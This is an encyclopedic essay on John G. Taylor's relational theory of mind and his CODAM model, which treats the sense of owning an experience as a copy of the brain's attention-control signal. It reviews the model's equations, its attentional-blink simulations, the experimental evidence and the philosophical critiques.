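# John G. Taylor's CODAM model of consciousness and his case for conscious machines

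## Who was John G. Taylor, and what was his first theory of the mind?

John Gerald Taylor (1931–2012) was a British mathematical physicist who turned to the theory of neural networks and then to consciousness. His main work on consciousness is the CODAM (corollary discharge of attention movement) model. In this model, the brain controls its own attention much as an engineer's controller steers a machine, and the sense of owning an experience is a copy of the control signal. Taylor also argued that a machine could model a mind of this kind, and that someone might eventually build one. Before CODAM, he had worked for about twenty-five years on his first theory, the relational mind, in which an input gets its conscious content from the stored memories it excites.

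Taylor began working in theoretical physics in 1956 and contributed to high-energy physics, black holes, quantum gravity and string theory, according to Cutsuridis and Hussain's *In Memory of John G Taylor* (2013). King's College London gave him its established chair of applied mathematics in 1971, according to a college notice quoted in telescoper.blog's *R.I.P. Prof. John G. Taylor*. His former student Paul Bressloff recalls in Bressloff and Coombes's *Neural ‘Bubble’ Dynamics Revisited* (2013) that Taylor took up neural networks in the 1970s and returned to them in the late 1980s. In 1990 he founded the Centre for Neural Networks at King's, which he directed until he died on 10 March 2012. From 1996 to 1998 he analysed brain images as a guest scientist at the research centre in Jülich, Germany. He also wrote two books on the paranormal. He endorsed Uri Geller's metal-bending in *Superminds*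 (1975), but after his own laboratory tests were mostly negative, he rejected all such claims in *Science and the Supernatural* (1980).

One example of Taylor's work on the brain is his 1999 mathematical analysis of a flat sheet of neurons in which near neighbours excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another. A brief stimulus to such a sheet can leave behind a lasting round patch of activity, called a "bubble". Many researchers think that the brain holds items in working memory in this way, because groups of neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex fire while the animal is remembering a location and stop when the task is over. Taylor assumed that a neuron fires fully above some threshold κ and not at all below it, so he could describe the patch by one number, its radius Δ. The patch can hold its size only if the total input arriving at its edge, Ψ(Δ), equals κ. It is stable only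 if Ψ falls as the radius grows, since a patch that spreads slightly too far then gets too little input at its edge and shrinks back. As Bressloff and Coombes point out, Taylor considered only disturbances that keep the patch circular, and later work found that uneven disturbances can break up patches his analysis counted as stable.

### The problem of subjective experience

A theory of vision can explain how the brain tells a red apple from a green one, but a theory of consciousness must also explain why telling them apart comes with an experience of red. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the problem its standard form in 1974, when he asked what it is like to be a bat. A zoologist can learn any amount about a bat's sonar, but the bat's experience exists only from the bat's own point of view, and physical science progresses by describing things independently of any particular point of view.

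Taylor (1995), in *We have the technology*, an article for the Times Higher Education Supplement, took Nagel's question as the hardest one facing him, but thought new instruments had made it more tractable. Positron emission tomography, magnetic resonance imaging, and electrical and magnetic recording from the scalp let researchers observe the brain of a conscious subject performing a task. He expected that over the following decade or so these methods would yield flow charts showing which region passes activity to which, in what order, and what mental operation goes with each step. He said that a flow chart would not answer Nagel's question but would constrain a theory that started from consciousness itself. To develop such a theory, he had to say what kinds of consciousness there are.

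Taylor thought there were two kinds of consciousness. The first is bare awareness of external objects, which he called "raw feels". It comes first whenever an input arouses any consciousness, and other animals may have something like it, if only dimly. The second is awareness of oneself, with one's past, beliefs, fears and goals, which Taylor thought was special to humans. He thought that one kind tends to weaken as the other strengthens. Someone absorbed in a task has raw feels but hardly any sense of self, and says afterwards "I lost myself in my work". Someone resting quietly after a hard day has a strong sense of self and notices the surroundings less.

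### The relational mind

Taylor's theory of raw feels goes back to 1973. On his account, light from an object sets off activity in the visual parts of the brain, but this activity does not yet have conscious content. It spreads to stored traces of earlier experience and excites the ones most strongly related to the present input. These traces include semantic memories, which hold general knowledge, such as what a dog is, and episodic memories, which hold particular events, such as the afternoon a dog bit you. The activity in these memories, through its relation to the input, gives the input its content and meaning. In *Neural networks and the mind*, Taylor (1998) developed the idea into a two-stage model of how phenomenal experience emerges.

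The philosopher Paul Bohan Broderick gives the example of sunlight. A person becomes conscious of sunlight only because its particular shade evokes specific memories, not merely because light reaches the retina. Broderick stresses in his 2002 review of *The Race for Consciousness* that the theory is more exacting than this example suggests. Most perceptions and memories never become conscious, and Taylor tried to specify which relations between them produce consciousness.

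Those relations hold between events inside one head, and Taylor insisted that the brain's surroundings play no part in making a state conscious, a position philosophers call internalism. Broderick suspected that the theory was less purely internalist than Taylor believed. A memory is a trace of past contact with an external object, so if memories determine the content of experience, the outside world helps determine it too. This point does not damage the theory, but it matters to anyone applying it. Two brains in the same momentary state of sensory excitation would have different experiences if they had different pasts, and a system with no past would apparently have no conscious content at all. An entirely new sensation is therefore hard to explain. Taylor could reply that even a new taste excites general memories of tasting, but this makes it hard to account for the novelty itself.

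Raw feels do not include a self, so Taylor added a module to account for one. It monitors "self" activity, which consists of autobiographical memories, goals, beliefs, and predictions of what the person's current actions will bring about, and compares it with the activity that external objects have aroused, already coded as raw feels. He described this process as one of "I" versus "them", and claimed that it produces the more subjective features of consciousness. Prediction is also central to CODAM.

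The following example, which is not Taylor's own, illustrates the theory. A man on a railway platform sees his old teacher's face in the crowd. His visual cortex registers the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. This pattern excites general memories (a face, an elderly woman, a teacher) and particular ones (a classroom, a smell of chalk, a bad mark in geography). In the theory, his experience of seeing his teacher consists in the relation between the pattern and these memories. The stranger next to him receives nearly the same light but has no memories of the teacher, and so sees only an elderly woman. So far the man's experience is a raw feel with no self in it. The monitoring module then compares the face with his stored facts about himself: that he was a lazy pupil, that he wants to catch the 5.40, that she will turn round if he waves. This comparison produces a division between himself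 and her.

Taylor thought that the monitoring module could also explain a puzzle raised by David Hume, who reported that when he looked inward for his self, he found only perceptions and never the self that was having them. Taylor's explanation is that the module needs something to compare. When a person tries to attend to the self alone, the activity on both sides of the comparison is suppressed. The module then has only its own operation to work on, and it becomes inactive. Taylor compared this to a football referee who loses control of the match because he is tracking only his own actions. The account fits his remark that the sense of self is strongest on a quiet evening, because a person at rest still has plenty of memories and plans to feed into the module. It is an ingenious use of the theory, and it commits Taylor to the view that there can be no self without content, since the self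 depends on comparison.

Taylor claimed that a model of this sort could in principle describe any content of inner experience. He allowed that the experience itself remained the "property" of the experiencer, but he did not think this a defect, since a physicist's model of the electron describes the electron without being one. The comparison is fair as a remark about science in general, but it doesn't quite answer Nagel. His complaint was that even a complete description of a brain would leave out a fact about the person whose brain it is, and nobody supposes that a complete description of the electron would have a similar gap.

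### *The Race for Consciousness* and its critics

Taylor gave the theory its fullest statement in *The race for consciousness* (1999), a book of nearly four hundred pages from MIT Press. The publisher summarized its thesis on the jacket as the claim that consciousness arises through relations between brain states, especially those that involve memories of personal experiences. The title refers to a horse race in which rival theories compete to reach a full scientific explanation of consciousness. Taylor surveyed these theories and presented his own.

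Reviews of Taylor's *The Race for Consciousness* (1999) were mixed. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer found the book sophisticated and sometimes hard going for lay readers, and reported Taylor's claim that the theory was open to both empirical and mathematical proof. Thomas (2001), in *Review of John Taylor, The Race for Consciousness*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, took the book to have two aims, to survey consciousness studies and to persuade readers that Taylor's theory was the most promising, and concluded that "neither aim is very well realized." Broderick was kinder, praising the detail and the history of neuroscience, but he thought the racing metaphor a poor choice because the research teams do not share the same goal and none is about to pull ahead.

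Broderick's serious objection concerns the goal Taylor set. Taylor said it was to solve what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is why physical processing should come with any experience at all. But he restated the problem as a search for the sufficient conditions for consciousness, meaning the features that neural activity has when it becomes conscious. Chalmers asks why those conditions, whatever they are, are sufficient. The difference shows in how Taylor handled zombies, imaginary beings that work exactly as humans do but feel nothing. Taylor treated them as an empirical matter. Chalmers already grants that there are probably no zombies, and uses the thought experiment to show that explaining structure and function does not explain why experience accompanies them.

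Broderick seems right about this, but the lesser achievement would still be very valuable. A theory that correctly listed the sufficient conditions for consciousness would settle which animals and which unresponsive patients are conscious, even if nobody could explain why those conditions were the right ones. Broderick, writing as a non-scientist, gave Taylor's account "a fair chance of being correct" as an answer to the question it actually addressed.

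D. W. Salt, who headed a university division of computing, had made a similar complaint about the self in a letter to the paper about the 1995 article. Salt wrote that Taylor was relying on the sheer weight of relations in a person's mind, and a comparison of its present and earlier contents, to produce a feeling of self. Salt accepted that a computer program can monitor itself and use associative memory, in which one stored item calls up another, but argued that neither fact explains how subjective experience arises. Salt added that Taylor was in effect treating consciousness as epiphenomenal, a by-product with no effects of its own.

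In *Neural path is a grey matter*, Taylor (1995) replied that he had never called consciousness epiphenomenal and believed the opposite, because he thought it involved the most crucial circuitry in the brain. He was right about that. Salt had also slightly misdescribed the theory, which relies on particular relations rather than their number, and whose module compares self with outside rather than present with past. Salt's main objection still stands after these corrections. A programmer can write an associative memory and attach a comparator to it in an afternoon. Either the resulting program has some feeling of self, or the theory has left out whatever makes the difference. Taylor replied that the neural approach could be tested and should in time be able to answer such questions scientifically, so he promised an explanation without giving one.

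The gap remains because the "I" side of the comparison consists of autobiographical memories, goals, beliefs and predictions, which are all further contents. A module can sort contents into two groups and label one of them "I", but the labelling does not supply anyone to whom either group appears. Taylor (2007) later sharpened the difficulty in *CODAM*, observing that no list of attributes can pick out the "I" without risk of error, since mischievous friends might have tampered with the evidence, for instance by putting another face in one's mirror. Yet a person in pain cannot be mistaken about who is in pain, a point he took from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Checking incoming signals against stored facts about oneself, however, can go wrong. Someone with severe amnesia has few such facts to check against but still feels a headache as his or her own.

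By then Taylor divided consciousness into content and an owner of the content. He thought that many existing models could support the content, and that the owner was the hardest part to build into any neural model. He had already drawn the distinction in 2002. In *An Attention-Based Control Model of Consciousness (CODAM)*, Taylor adopted the idea of a pre-reflective self from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. This self is a sense of ownership that is there before anyone thinks about it, and without it content would belong to nobody. He now also took seriously the reports of meditators who describe awareness with no content at all. The monitoring module of 1995 could not produce such a state, because it shuts down when it has nothing to compare. Taylor (2013), in *Solving the mind-body problem by the CODAM neural model of consciousness?*, dated the introduction of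 CODAM to 1999 and 2000 and cited *The Race for Consciousness* as its first source. The book that stated the relational theory most fully therefore also contained the beginnings of CODAM, its successor, in which the owner comes from the control of attention and not from memory.

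## How is the CODAM model supposed to produce consciousness?

CODAM starts from a mechanism that physiologists had already proposed for the control of movement. When a person's eyes turn left, the image of the room slides across the retinas, yet the room seems to stay still. The usual explanation is that the brain region commanding the eye muscles also sends a copy of the command to the regions that process vision, which can then allow for the coming shift. This copy is called the corollary discharge, or efference copy. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed it in 1950, and Roger Sperry proposed it independently the same year. Sperry had surgically turned a fish's eye upside down and found that the fish kept swimming in circles. He thought each turn moved the image the opposite way from what the copy had prepared the brain for, so the mismatch grew instead of cancelling and drove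 the fish further round.

Touch poses the same problem as vision, since the brain can receive the same signal when a hand hits something as when something hits the hand. Crapse and Sommer, in *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom*, call copying movement commands a ubiquitous solution. But some effects that researchers credit to the copy may have simpler causes. *Lawful kinematics link eye movements to the limits of high-speed perception* suggests that the characteristic pattern of the image's sweep during a fast eye movement may be enough to keep people from noticing it, without any precisely timed message from motor to sensory areas. The paper accepts that the copy exists in many species and supports motor control.

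Taylor applied the idea to attention, which can move even when the eyes do not. Brain imaging had distinguished the regions that control attention, mainly in the parietal and prefrontal cortex, from the sensory and motor regions whose activity they amplify or suppress. If the first set sends commands to the second, those commands could be copied. This is an argument from analogy, because a controller can work without copying its signals. Engineers already used such copies, and Taylor thought they were so useful that evolution would probably have produced them too.

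### The modules

When a woman looks for a friend in a crowd, light from the faces activates CODAM's input module, which stands for early visual cortex. The activity then passes up to the object map, which holds learned representations of whole objects. The goals module, in the prefrontal cortex, holds what she is looking for. A goal can come from a task, as here, or from a stimulus too striking to ignore, such as a fire alarm. The goal then biases the inverse model controller. In engineering, an inverse model works backwards from a desired state to the command that will produce it. Here the desired state is that the friend's face stands out, and the command is a signal that amplifies the activity for that face and damps it for the others.

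On their own, these modules form a "ballistic" controller, which issues a command without predicting the result or correcting errors. Taylor put most existing models of attention in this class, including the influential "biased competition" model, in which stimuli compete for attention and goals bias the outcome. In *The full codam model*, Taylor (2013) wrote that he designed CODAM to go beyond ballistic control by adding a predictor and an error corrector.

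The predictor is the forward model. It uses the visual input and the attention copy signal to estimate the upcoming state of the attended part of the world. In the example, it can represent the friend's face as the coming object of attention before the amplified activity for the face has arrived. That activity must then cross a threshold to enter the working memory buffer, where it becomes available for report, reasoning and planning. The monitor compares the goal with the predicted state, and later with the actual contents of the buffer, and sends any error back to the controller. If a stranger in a similar coat has caught the woman's attention, the error signal helps redirect it.

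An engineer's estimator normally tracks the whole system under control, such as a boiler or an aircraft. In *Towards a Control Theory of Attention*, Taylor (2006) stressed that CODAM's estimator tracks only the attended part. The estimate leaves out everything else because the purpose of attention is to exclude it.

Taylor was inconsistent about where the copy waits. The caption to the main diagram in his 2007 paper puts the copy's buffer in the monitor, but the text puts it in the forward model. The text is the better guide, because it agrees with the slides for a talk, *Attention & Consciousness as Control Systems in the Brain*, in which Taylor split the forward model into one buffer for the copy and another for the sensory input. The second of these is the working memory buffer. The slides also proposed a brain site and a time after the stimulus for most of the modules:

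| Module | What it does | Proposed site | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Processes simple features | Visual areas V1 to V4 | 50 ms |
| Object map | Represents whole objects | Fusiform gyrus | 170 and 400 ms |
| Goals | Hold the desired state | Prefrontal cortex | 120–140 ms for a striking stimulus; set in advance for a task |
| Inverse model controller | Moves attention | Upper parietal lobe | 200 ms |
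| Copy buffer | Holds the attention copy signal | Not given | 180–240 ms, marked as uncertain |
| Working memory buffer | Holds content for report | Parietal lobe | 300 ms |
| Monitor | Computes the error | Cingulate cortex | Not given |

### The loop in equations

Taylor's 2006 paper states the model as a short set of equations. In simplified notation, let g be the activity of the goal, u the control signal, s the activity of a stimulus in the lower visual areas and I the input from outside. The ballistic part is then

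τ du/dt = −u + g

τ ds/dt = −s + Wu + W′uI

where τ sets the speed of response. In the first equation, the control signal grows until it matches the goal. In the second, it raises the stimulus activity in two ways, by adding to it directly (Wu) and by multiplying the incoming signal (W′uI). Researchers disagreed about which of these attention really does, so Taylor kept both. The working memory buffer b is equal to s when s is above a threshold, and to zero otherwise.

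CODAM adds a copy c and an error e:

c = u

τ du/dt = −u + g + kc

e = |g − c| + |g − b|

The term kc feeds the copy back to strengthen the command. A simple case, which Taylor did not work out, shows how this saves time. Suppose the goal is 1 and the control signal starts at 0. Without the copy, the signal takes 2.3τ to reach 0.9. With k = 0.5, it takes about 1.2τ, roughly half the time. But it then continues towards 2, overshooting the goal, so something has to switch the copy off soon afterwards. In CODAM, the arrival of the attended input in working memory switches it off.

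The monitor uses only one half of the error formula at a time. At first it compares the goal with the copy, and once the buffer fills, it compares the goal with the buffer instead. The copy thus stands in for a result that has not yet arrived. But since c equals u, the early comparison can detect only a wrong command, not a failure of the visual areas to respond to a correct one. The forward model that Taylor described in words does better because it also takes in the stimulus, but the 2006 equations leave out this input. They also add the error to the stimulus activity, although in the paper's text the error goes to the controller.

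Taylor used the same loop to explain rehearsal, which people use to keep a telephone number in mind. When an item's activity in the buffer falls below a threshold, the monitor registers an error and attention returns to the item. He showed that attention would probably have to add activity to the fading item. If attention only strengthened the connections among the neurons holding the item, the activity would fade more slowly but would not recover.

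### The attentional blink

The best-developed application of CODAM is to the attentional blink. In a typical experiment, white digits appear one after another in the same place, at about ten per second, and the viewer has to report two letters that appear among them. Hommel, Kessler and colleagues (2006), in *How the brain blinks*, explain that people often miss the second letter if it falls within a certain time window after the first. They do worst when the gap is about 300 milliseconds, or three items, and better when it is shorter or longer. The digits that follow each letter also mask it. According to Taylor's slides, the blink becomes much weaker if nothing masks the first letter, and disappears if nothing masks the second.

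Fragopanagos, Kockelkoren and Taylor simulated the blink with CODAM in 2005. In the simulation, the controller responds to the first letter after about 200 milliseconds. The copy of its attention signal enters its buffer and helps the letter into working memory, where activity peaks between about 350 and 500 milliseconds. The second letter appears during this process, at 300 milliseconds, and is inhibited in two places. In the working memory buffer, activity for the first letter suppresses the emerging activity for the second. At the controller, the copy of the first letter's attention signal suppresses commands to attend to anything else, and the monitor adds to this suppression while it boosts the first letter. The second letter therefore gets little amplification and little help from a copy of its own attention signal, and it does not reach the threshold for report.

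The simulation also accounts for the effect of masking the first letter. The digit that follows it damages the letter's representation, so the monitor has to boost the letter more, which inhibits everything else more strongly. When Taylor's group left this digit out of the simulation, the blink shrank, as it does in people.

A model can produce some kind of blink without a copy signal, as long as the first letter keeps the second out. With a copy signal, the second letter can also disturb the first, which is a more distinctive result. In *Resolving some confusions over attention and consciousness*, Taylor and Fragopanagos (2007) added an inhibitory connection from the copy buffer to competing items in working memory and ran the model at connection strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1. At full strength, the copy signal for the second letter cut working memory activity for the first by about ten per cent.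 They saw a match with recordings from human brains, but they had chosen the strengths themselves, so the simulation shows only that a copy could have this effect.

The same paper simulated a kind of masking in which an object and four dots appear together for 83 milliseconds. When the dots vanished with the object, the object's activity in the working memory buffer was twice that of the dots. When the dots stayed on for another 600 milliseconds, they won the competition and the object's activity stayed below the level needed for report. The copy signal for the object was almost identical in the two cases. In CODAM, then, attention is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, because the copy and the amplified input must both reach their buffers.

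### From the copy to the owner

One could accept the model so far as a theory of attention without believing that it explains consciousness. To explain consciousness, Taylor matched its two components, content and owner, to parts of the model. Content arises when amplified activity enters the working memory buffer, while matching activity in lower sensory areas supplies the detail. The owner is the attention copy signal while it waits in its own buffer. In 2002 he put this wait at 100 to 200 milliseconds. During the wait, the brain has a signal that a particular input is on its way to consciousness, but the input has not arrived. When it does, it suppresses the copy.

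Taylor thought that this signal had the right features to be the pre-reflective self. It comes before content and, as a command about where attention should go, has no sensory content of its own. It also avoids a regress that Taylor took from the philosopher Dan Zahavi. If people know their perceptions as their own by reflecting on them, they must also know that the reflection belongs to the same mind as the perception. If that takes a further act of reflection, the series never ends. If it doesn't, because the reflection is already aware of itself, the theory has assumed what it was meant to explain. CODAM needs no such reflection, because the control signal splits into two branches, one that moves attention and one that serves as the owner of the perception.

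He explained immunity to error about who is in pain in a similar way. While the copy is in its buffer, it helps the input that the controller has selected into working memory and keeps all other inputs out, so whatever becomes conscious is what the owner signal was already about. CODAM does not check experiences against stored facts about oneself, so no such check can go wrong, and the mechanism would work equally well in someone who had lost all autobiographical memory. If the inhibition is perfect, the mechanism does guarantee that the signal matches the content, but controlling which input arrives does not obviously guarantee whose experience it is.

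In 2002 Taylor identified the pre-reflective self with the buffered copy. He described this as a stronger claim than a functionalist one, by which he meant that the copy generates the sense of ownership. The functionalist claim would leave unknown steps between the signal and the experience, and a critic could ask how each one worked. There are no such steps if the copy is the sense of ownership. Taylor compared this identity to the discovery that light is electromagnetic radiation. James Clerk Maxwell showed that electromagnetic waves have the properties of light, not that they produce light as a further effect. An identity of this kind needs a close match of properties, and Taylor admitted that immunity to error and the reports of meditators were only a start.

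He did not keep to the strong version. In 2007 Taylor called the copy "the basis of the experience of ownership", and Taylor and Fragopanagos described it as generating that experience, the weaker claim he had earlier wanted to improve on. The masking simulation also has an awkward implication if the copy is the owner, because a viewer who misses the masked object should still briefly have a sense of owning an experience that never comes. Taylor asked in 2007 what people experience in such cases and whether anything is missing from it, but he had no answer.

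CODAM also changes the role of memory. Memories gave an experience its content in Taylor's relational theory, whereas in CODAM the owner signal helps make certain memories personal. In *On the neurodynamics of the creation of consciousness*, Taylor (2007) proposed that the hippocampus, which lays down memories of events, stores the owner signal and the content in the order they occur. To recall the event, the brain must replay the owner signal first, so the person remembers having been there. A fact such as the boiling point of water has no owner signal attached, and people can know it without remembering when they learned it.

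### Pure consciousness

Some meditators report awareness without content, known as pure consciousness experience. Most theories of consciousness cannot accommodate it because they treat all consciousness as consciousness of something. Taylor explained it as the pre-reflective self lasting longer than usual. In his view, everyone has the same experience for a fraction of a second whenever attention moves, usually without noticing it.

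The explanation uses the model's ordinary modules. Through long training, the meditator sets up a goal in the prefrontal cortex of having no content. The controller then directs attention to the attention copy signal itself, and the copy keeps all sensory input out of working memory. Normally, arriving content would end the copy after a moment, but here none arrives, so the copy can keep renewing itself for minutes or even hours. Taylor added that the copy signal occurs alongside activity in regions for emotion and memory, which might colour the experience as people enter and leave the state.

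Taylor cited several imaging studies of meditation in support. One, using positron emission tomography, found more activity in frontal regions and less in visual ones than during rest. Another, using magnetic resonance imaging, found increases in frontal and parietal regions and a decrease in early visual areas. A study of 20 practitioners of transcendental meditation found that electrical rhythms at the front of the head were more closely coordinated with those further back. CODAM predicts this pattern of active controlling regions and quiet sensory regions, but one would expect much the same of anyone concentrating hard with closed eyes. The tomography study examined relaxation in yoga and the magnetic resonance study examined the onset of meditation, so neither isolated the contentless state. None of the methods could pick out a copy signal, and the evidence that the state has no content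 still comes from what meditators say afterwards.

Taylor did not think the state was useful. He quoted the Zen master Hakuin's complaint that such meditators were "sitting like bumps on a log", and observed that a person in this state is out of touch with the world. This fits his view of the copy signal's normal function.

### What consciousness is for

In 2007 Taylor gave consciousness two functions, both performed by the attention copy signal. The signal speeds the attended input into working memory, and it lets the monitor correct a misdirected shift of attention before a distracter gets in. He thought that without the copy, content would come too slowly for survival, and that animals with faster and more accurate attention would be better at escaping predators. He left open whether the copy evolved with working memory or later, and whether clever birds such as crows have one.

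These functions put him at odds with a common reading of Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people made a movement whenever they chose. Electrical activity preparing for the movement began about 550 milliseconds beforehand, but people became aware of making the movement only about 200 milliseconds beforehand, which suggests that consciousness comes too late to start anything. Taylor replied that this delay of about 350 milliseconds is similar to the delay between a flash of light and awareness of the flash, so it is just the time that attention takes to operate. In his view, the movement was caused by a goal that the person had adopted earlier, on the experimenter's instructions. This makes the delay less mysterious, but he also concedes that awareness of the movement does not start it. The functions he gives consciousness concern the control of attention, and are more modest than the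 power to initiate actions that most people believe they have.

Taylor expected critics to say that he had built the two functions into the model. He replied that he had only borrowed standard devices from control theory, which engineers use because they work. That is a good reason to think a copy of the attention signal would be useful. But the same wiring would make any controller faster and more accurate, whether or not it felt anything. The functions therefore belong to consciousness only if Taylor was right to identify the copy with the owner.

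## Does the evidence support CODAM, and how does it differ from attention schema theory?

Taylor's claim that the copy is the owner could be wrong in two ways. The brain might not copy its attention signal at all, or it might make the copy and use it as CODAM describes without the copy being anyone's sense of ownership. Brain recordings can help test the first possibility, but assessing the second also requires philosophical argument.

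### Does the brain copy its attention signal?

Taylor's earliest simulation modelled an experiment by the psychologist Michael Posner. A person looks at the centre of a screen, an arrow points left or right, and then a target appears on one side. People respond faster when the arrow has pointed to the correct side, even if their eyes have not moved. Taylor and Rogers reproduced this benefit in 2002. Taylor and Fragopanagos later listed it among the effects that reduced versions of CODAM can explain. This limits its value as evidence for the copy, because a controller that sends its command early will speed up the response whether or not it keeps a copy.

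Taylor put more weight on brain recordings that Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene made during the attentional blink in 2005. Viewers saw a first target, a string of letters such as "OXXO", and then, three or eight screens later, a second target, a word such as "CINQ", and rated how visible the word had been. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and Dehaene (2026) still presents them in his lectures as evidence that conscious perception is all-or-nothing. Taylor and Fragopanagos were more interested in the brain waves. They took the N2, at about 200 milliseconds, to reflect the attention copy signal and the later P3 to reflect working memory. They read the recordings as showing that the N2 of the second target inhibited the P3 of the first, as in their simulation.

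That reading goes well beyond the data. Scalp voltages can show that one wave shrinks as another grows, but not that one signal suppresses the other, let alone that the suppressing signal is a copy of the command rather than the command itself. Two targets competing for a limited store could produce the same pattern. The timing also differs from CODAM's prediction. Sergent's group found that unseen words still produced normal early waves, and that responses to seen and unseen words diverged at about 270 milliseconds. In CODAM, the blink suppresses the command to attend to the second target, so a difference should appear by about 200 milliseconds. This mismatch is small, since Taylor had marked his own timing of the copy as uncertain.

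The best anatomical support comes from the N2pc, the part of the N2 that is stronger over the side of the brain opposite an attended object. In *Neural sources of focused attention in visual search*, Hopf, Luck, Girelli and colleagues (2000) used 148 sensors to record magnetic fields from the heads of six adults. They traced the N2pc to a source in the parietal lobe at 180 to 200 milliseconds and another in the visual areas of the occipital and temporal lobes at 220 to 240 milliseconds. They suggested that the parietal areas start a shift of attention and the visual areas carry it out. CODAM predicts this sequence, but so does a ballistic controller, because both involve a command followed by its effect. The copy of the command would be a third event, and Hopf's group explained their recordings without one.

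*On the control of visual spatial attention* (Jolicœur, Sessa and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment from Montreal that looks at first like evidence against CODAM. Sixteen students watched a stream of letters containing one white digit. A red digit and a green digit appeared on either side of the centre 200 or 800 milliseconds after the white one. Each student had to report the digit in one colour, and in some blocks the white digit as well. When they had to report both and the gap was 200 milliseconds, the N2pc almost vanished, yet they still named the coloured digit correctly more often than chance. Taylor and Fragopanagos had written that a P3 never occurs without an N2, so on their account these digits should not have reached working memory.

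But Jolicœur's group averaged all the trials, correct and incorrect, so they did not show that anyone saw a particular digit without an N2pc. They also offered two explanations. The digit's own signal may have been strong enough to support a correct answer without help from attention. Or attention may have gone to both sides at once, so that the activity in the two hemispheres cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one from the other. Only the first explanation would count against CODAM, and only if the students consciously saw the digits and were not just guessing well.

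Later work questioned whether the N2pc tracks shifts of attention. Zivony, Allon and colleagues (2018) ran an attentional blink experiment with two streams of letters, in which a distractor of the target's colour appeared just before the second target. They concluded in *Dissociating between the N2pc and attentional shifting* that a missing N2pc does not show that attention failed to shift. This helps defend CODAM against Jolicœur's result but weakens the support from Hopf's, since Taylor needed the N2pc to mark the controller's command.

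The most recent evidence concerns CODAM's account of the blink. Schiano Lomoriello, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The Time Course of Attention Engagement*, reanalysed recordings from people picking letters out of a single stream of digits, with each character shown for 84 milliseconds. Every character appeared in the centre, so they looked for a two-sided version of the N2pc by subtracting the response to a final digit from the response to a final letter. This wave persisted during the blink, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found that the P3 came late. They concluded that people still attend to the second target and that most of the difficulty arises afterwards. CODAM places the difficulty both in working memory and at the controller, so the result supports the role of working memory but counts against that of the controller. It isn't decisive, because nothing masked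 the final letter, and an unmasked second target usually escapes the blink.

In the book that came out the year after his death, Taylor acknowledged that CODAM's basic problem over the previous decade had been the lack of clear experimental evidence for a copy of the attention command. He described Sergent's recordings as only a first sighting that needed further data, and he also drew on recordings from other laboratories, including those of Hopf and Jolicœur. The evidence for a copy of eye-movement commands is much stronger. *Altered Effective Connectivity Within a Thalamocortical Corollary Discharge Network* describes established tests that measure how that copy affects both what people see and where they look next. For comparable evidence for CODAM, researchers would need to find a signal that matches the attention controller's command but is separate from the controller, and show that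 blocking it makes attention slower and less accurate.

### Can consciousness and attention come apart?

Even if the copy exists, it can be the owner of every experience only if consciousness requires attention. Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in 2006 that the two are distinct brain processes. Part of their evidence, as Taylor and Fragopanagos report it, came from people who did a letter task in the centre of a screen while also saying whether a picture at the edge contained an animal. They did this without slowing down, although the central task should have taken up their attention.

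Taylor and Fragopanagos replied that the subjects had trained for up to ten hours and might have developed an automatic route from picture to response. Alternatively, the subjects might have split their attention between two places, which other experiments had shown to be possible. Brain imaging could reveal an automatic route, because researchers already knew which regions take over when a task becomes automatic. The reply is sensible, but an automatic route would explain only the correct answers, not any experience of the animals. If the subjects consciously saw the animals, only split attention could reconcile the result with CODAM.

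Victor Lamme had drawn a similar conclusion from change blindness, the failure to notice changes across an interruption. In one version, viewers saw eight bars in a ring for half a second, then a grey screen, then the bars again, and had to say whether the bar marked by a cue had turned. They were right 100 per cent of the time when the cue came with the first display, 90 per cent when it came during the grey screen, and 60 per cent when it came with the second display. The 90 per cent score suggests that, for a moment, viewers retain more bars than they can later report. Lamme took this as a sign that people are briefly conscious of more than they attend to.

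Taylor and Fragopanagos simulated the experiment by spreading attention thinly over the whole ring. In the model's working memory, activity for the cued bar fell from 4 units with the earliest cue to 0.9, the background level, when the cue came 1,500 milliseconds into the grey screen. This matches the direction of the human results, though they left a numerical fit for later work. But they assumed that viewers attend to all eight bars at first, which is the point in dispute, so the simulation shows that CODAM can accommodate the finding but doesn't show that Lamme was wrong.

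The opposite case, attention without consciousness, is easier for CODAM. GY, a patient with blindsight, could respond to objects in part of his visual field while reporting that he saw nothing there. In a 1999 experiment, an arrow he could see indicated where a bar would appear in his blind field, and it was correct on 80 per cent of trials. He judged the bar's orientation much better than chance without being aware of the bar. Taylor and Fragopanagos suggested that GY's brain had produced both the attention signal and its copy, but the bar had not fully reached working memory. This is consistent with CODAM, but it raises the same difficulty as masked objects. If the copy is the owner, GY should have had a sense of ownership with nothing to own on every such trial.

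These replies show that none of the experiments refutes CODAM. They also make CODAM harder to refute, because Taylor and Fragopanagos allow attention to be split or spread thinly, and allow correct responses without attention. A critic would need to show that someone was conscious of an object that received no attention at all, and it is not clear how anyone could do that.

### Would the copy make the sensation one's own?

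The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara agrees that efference copies are the key to consciousness but thinks Taylor chose the wrong one. In *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021), he objects that if the owner is a copy of the command that moves attention, ownership should attach to the movement of attention and not to the sensation. He compares a finger that reaches out and touches an object with a still finger that is hit by a moving object. In the second case the person does not move, so Taylor's model seems to imply that there is no command, copy or sensation. Yet this is when people most clearly feel something happening to the finger.

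Vallortigara then conceded that this inference was "probably unfair", because attention does not depend only on bodily movement. He was right to concede this, since a knock on the finger is the sort of striking stimulus that sets off the controller in CODAM. His broader objection is more serious, because Taylor himself had stated in *Paying attention to consciousness* that attention does not bind the buffered copy to the content of consciousness. Something else must then join the owner to the sensation, and it is not obvious that the copy does this by controlling which input arrives.

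Vallortigara closes this gap by making the copy part of the sensation. On his account, the body reacts to every touch, and the brain copies the command for that reaction. The copy makes the touch feel like something happening to oneself. When a person reaches out, the command for the arm movement cancels this copy, so the person notices the object and not the finger. In *On the neurodynamics of the creation of consciousness*, Taylor had rejected a bodily origin for the self, arguing that the experiments showed no pre-reflective self based on body signals. Vallortigara also would not expect sensation in an organism that stays fixed in one place, whereas CODAM's only requirement for experience is attention that can move.

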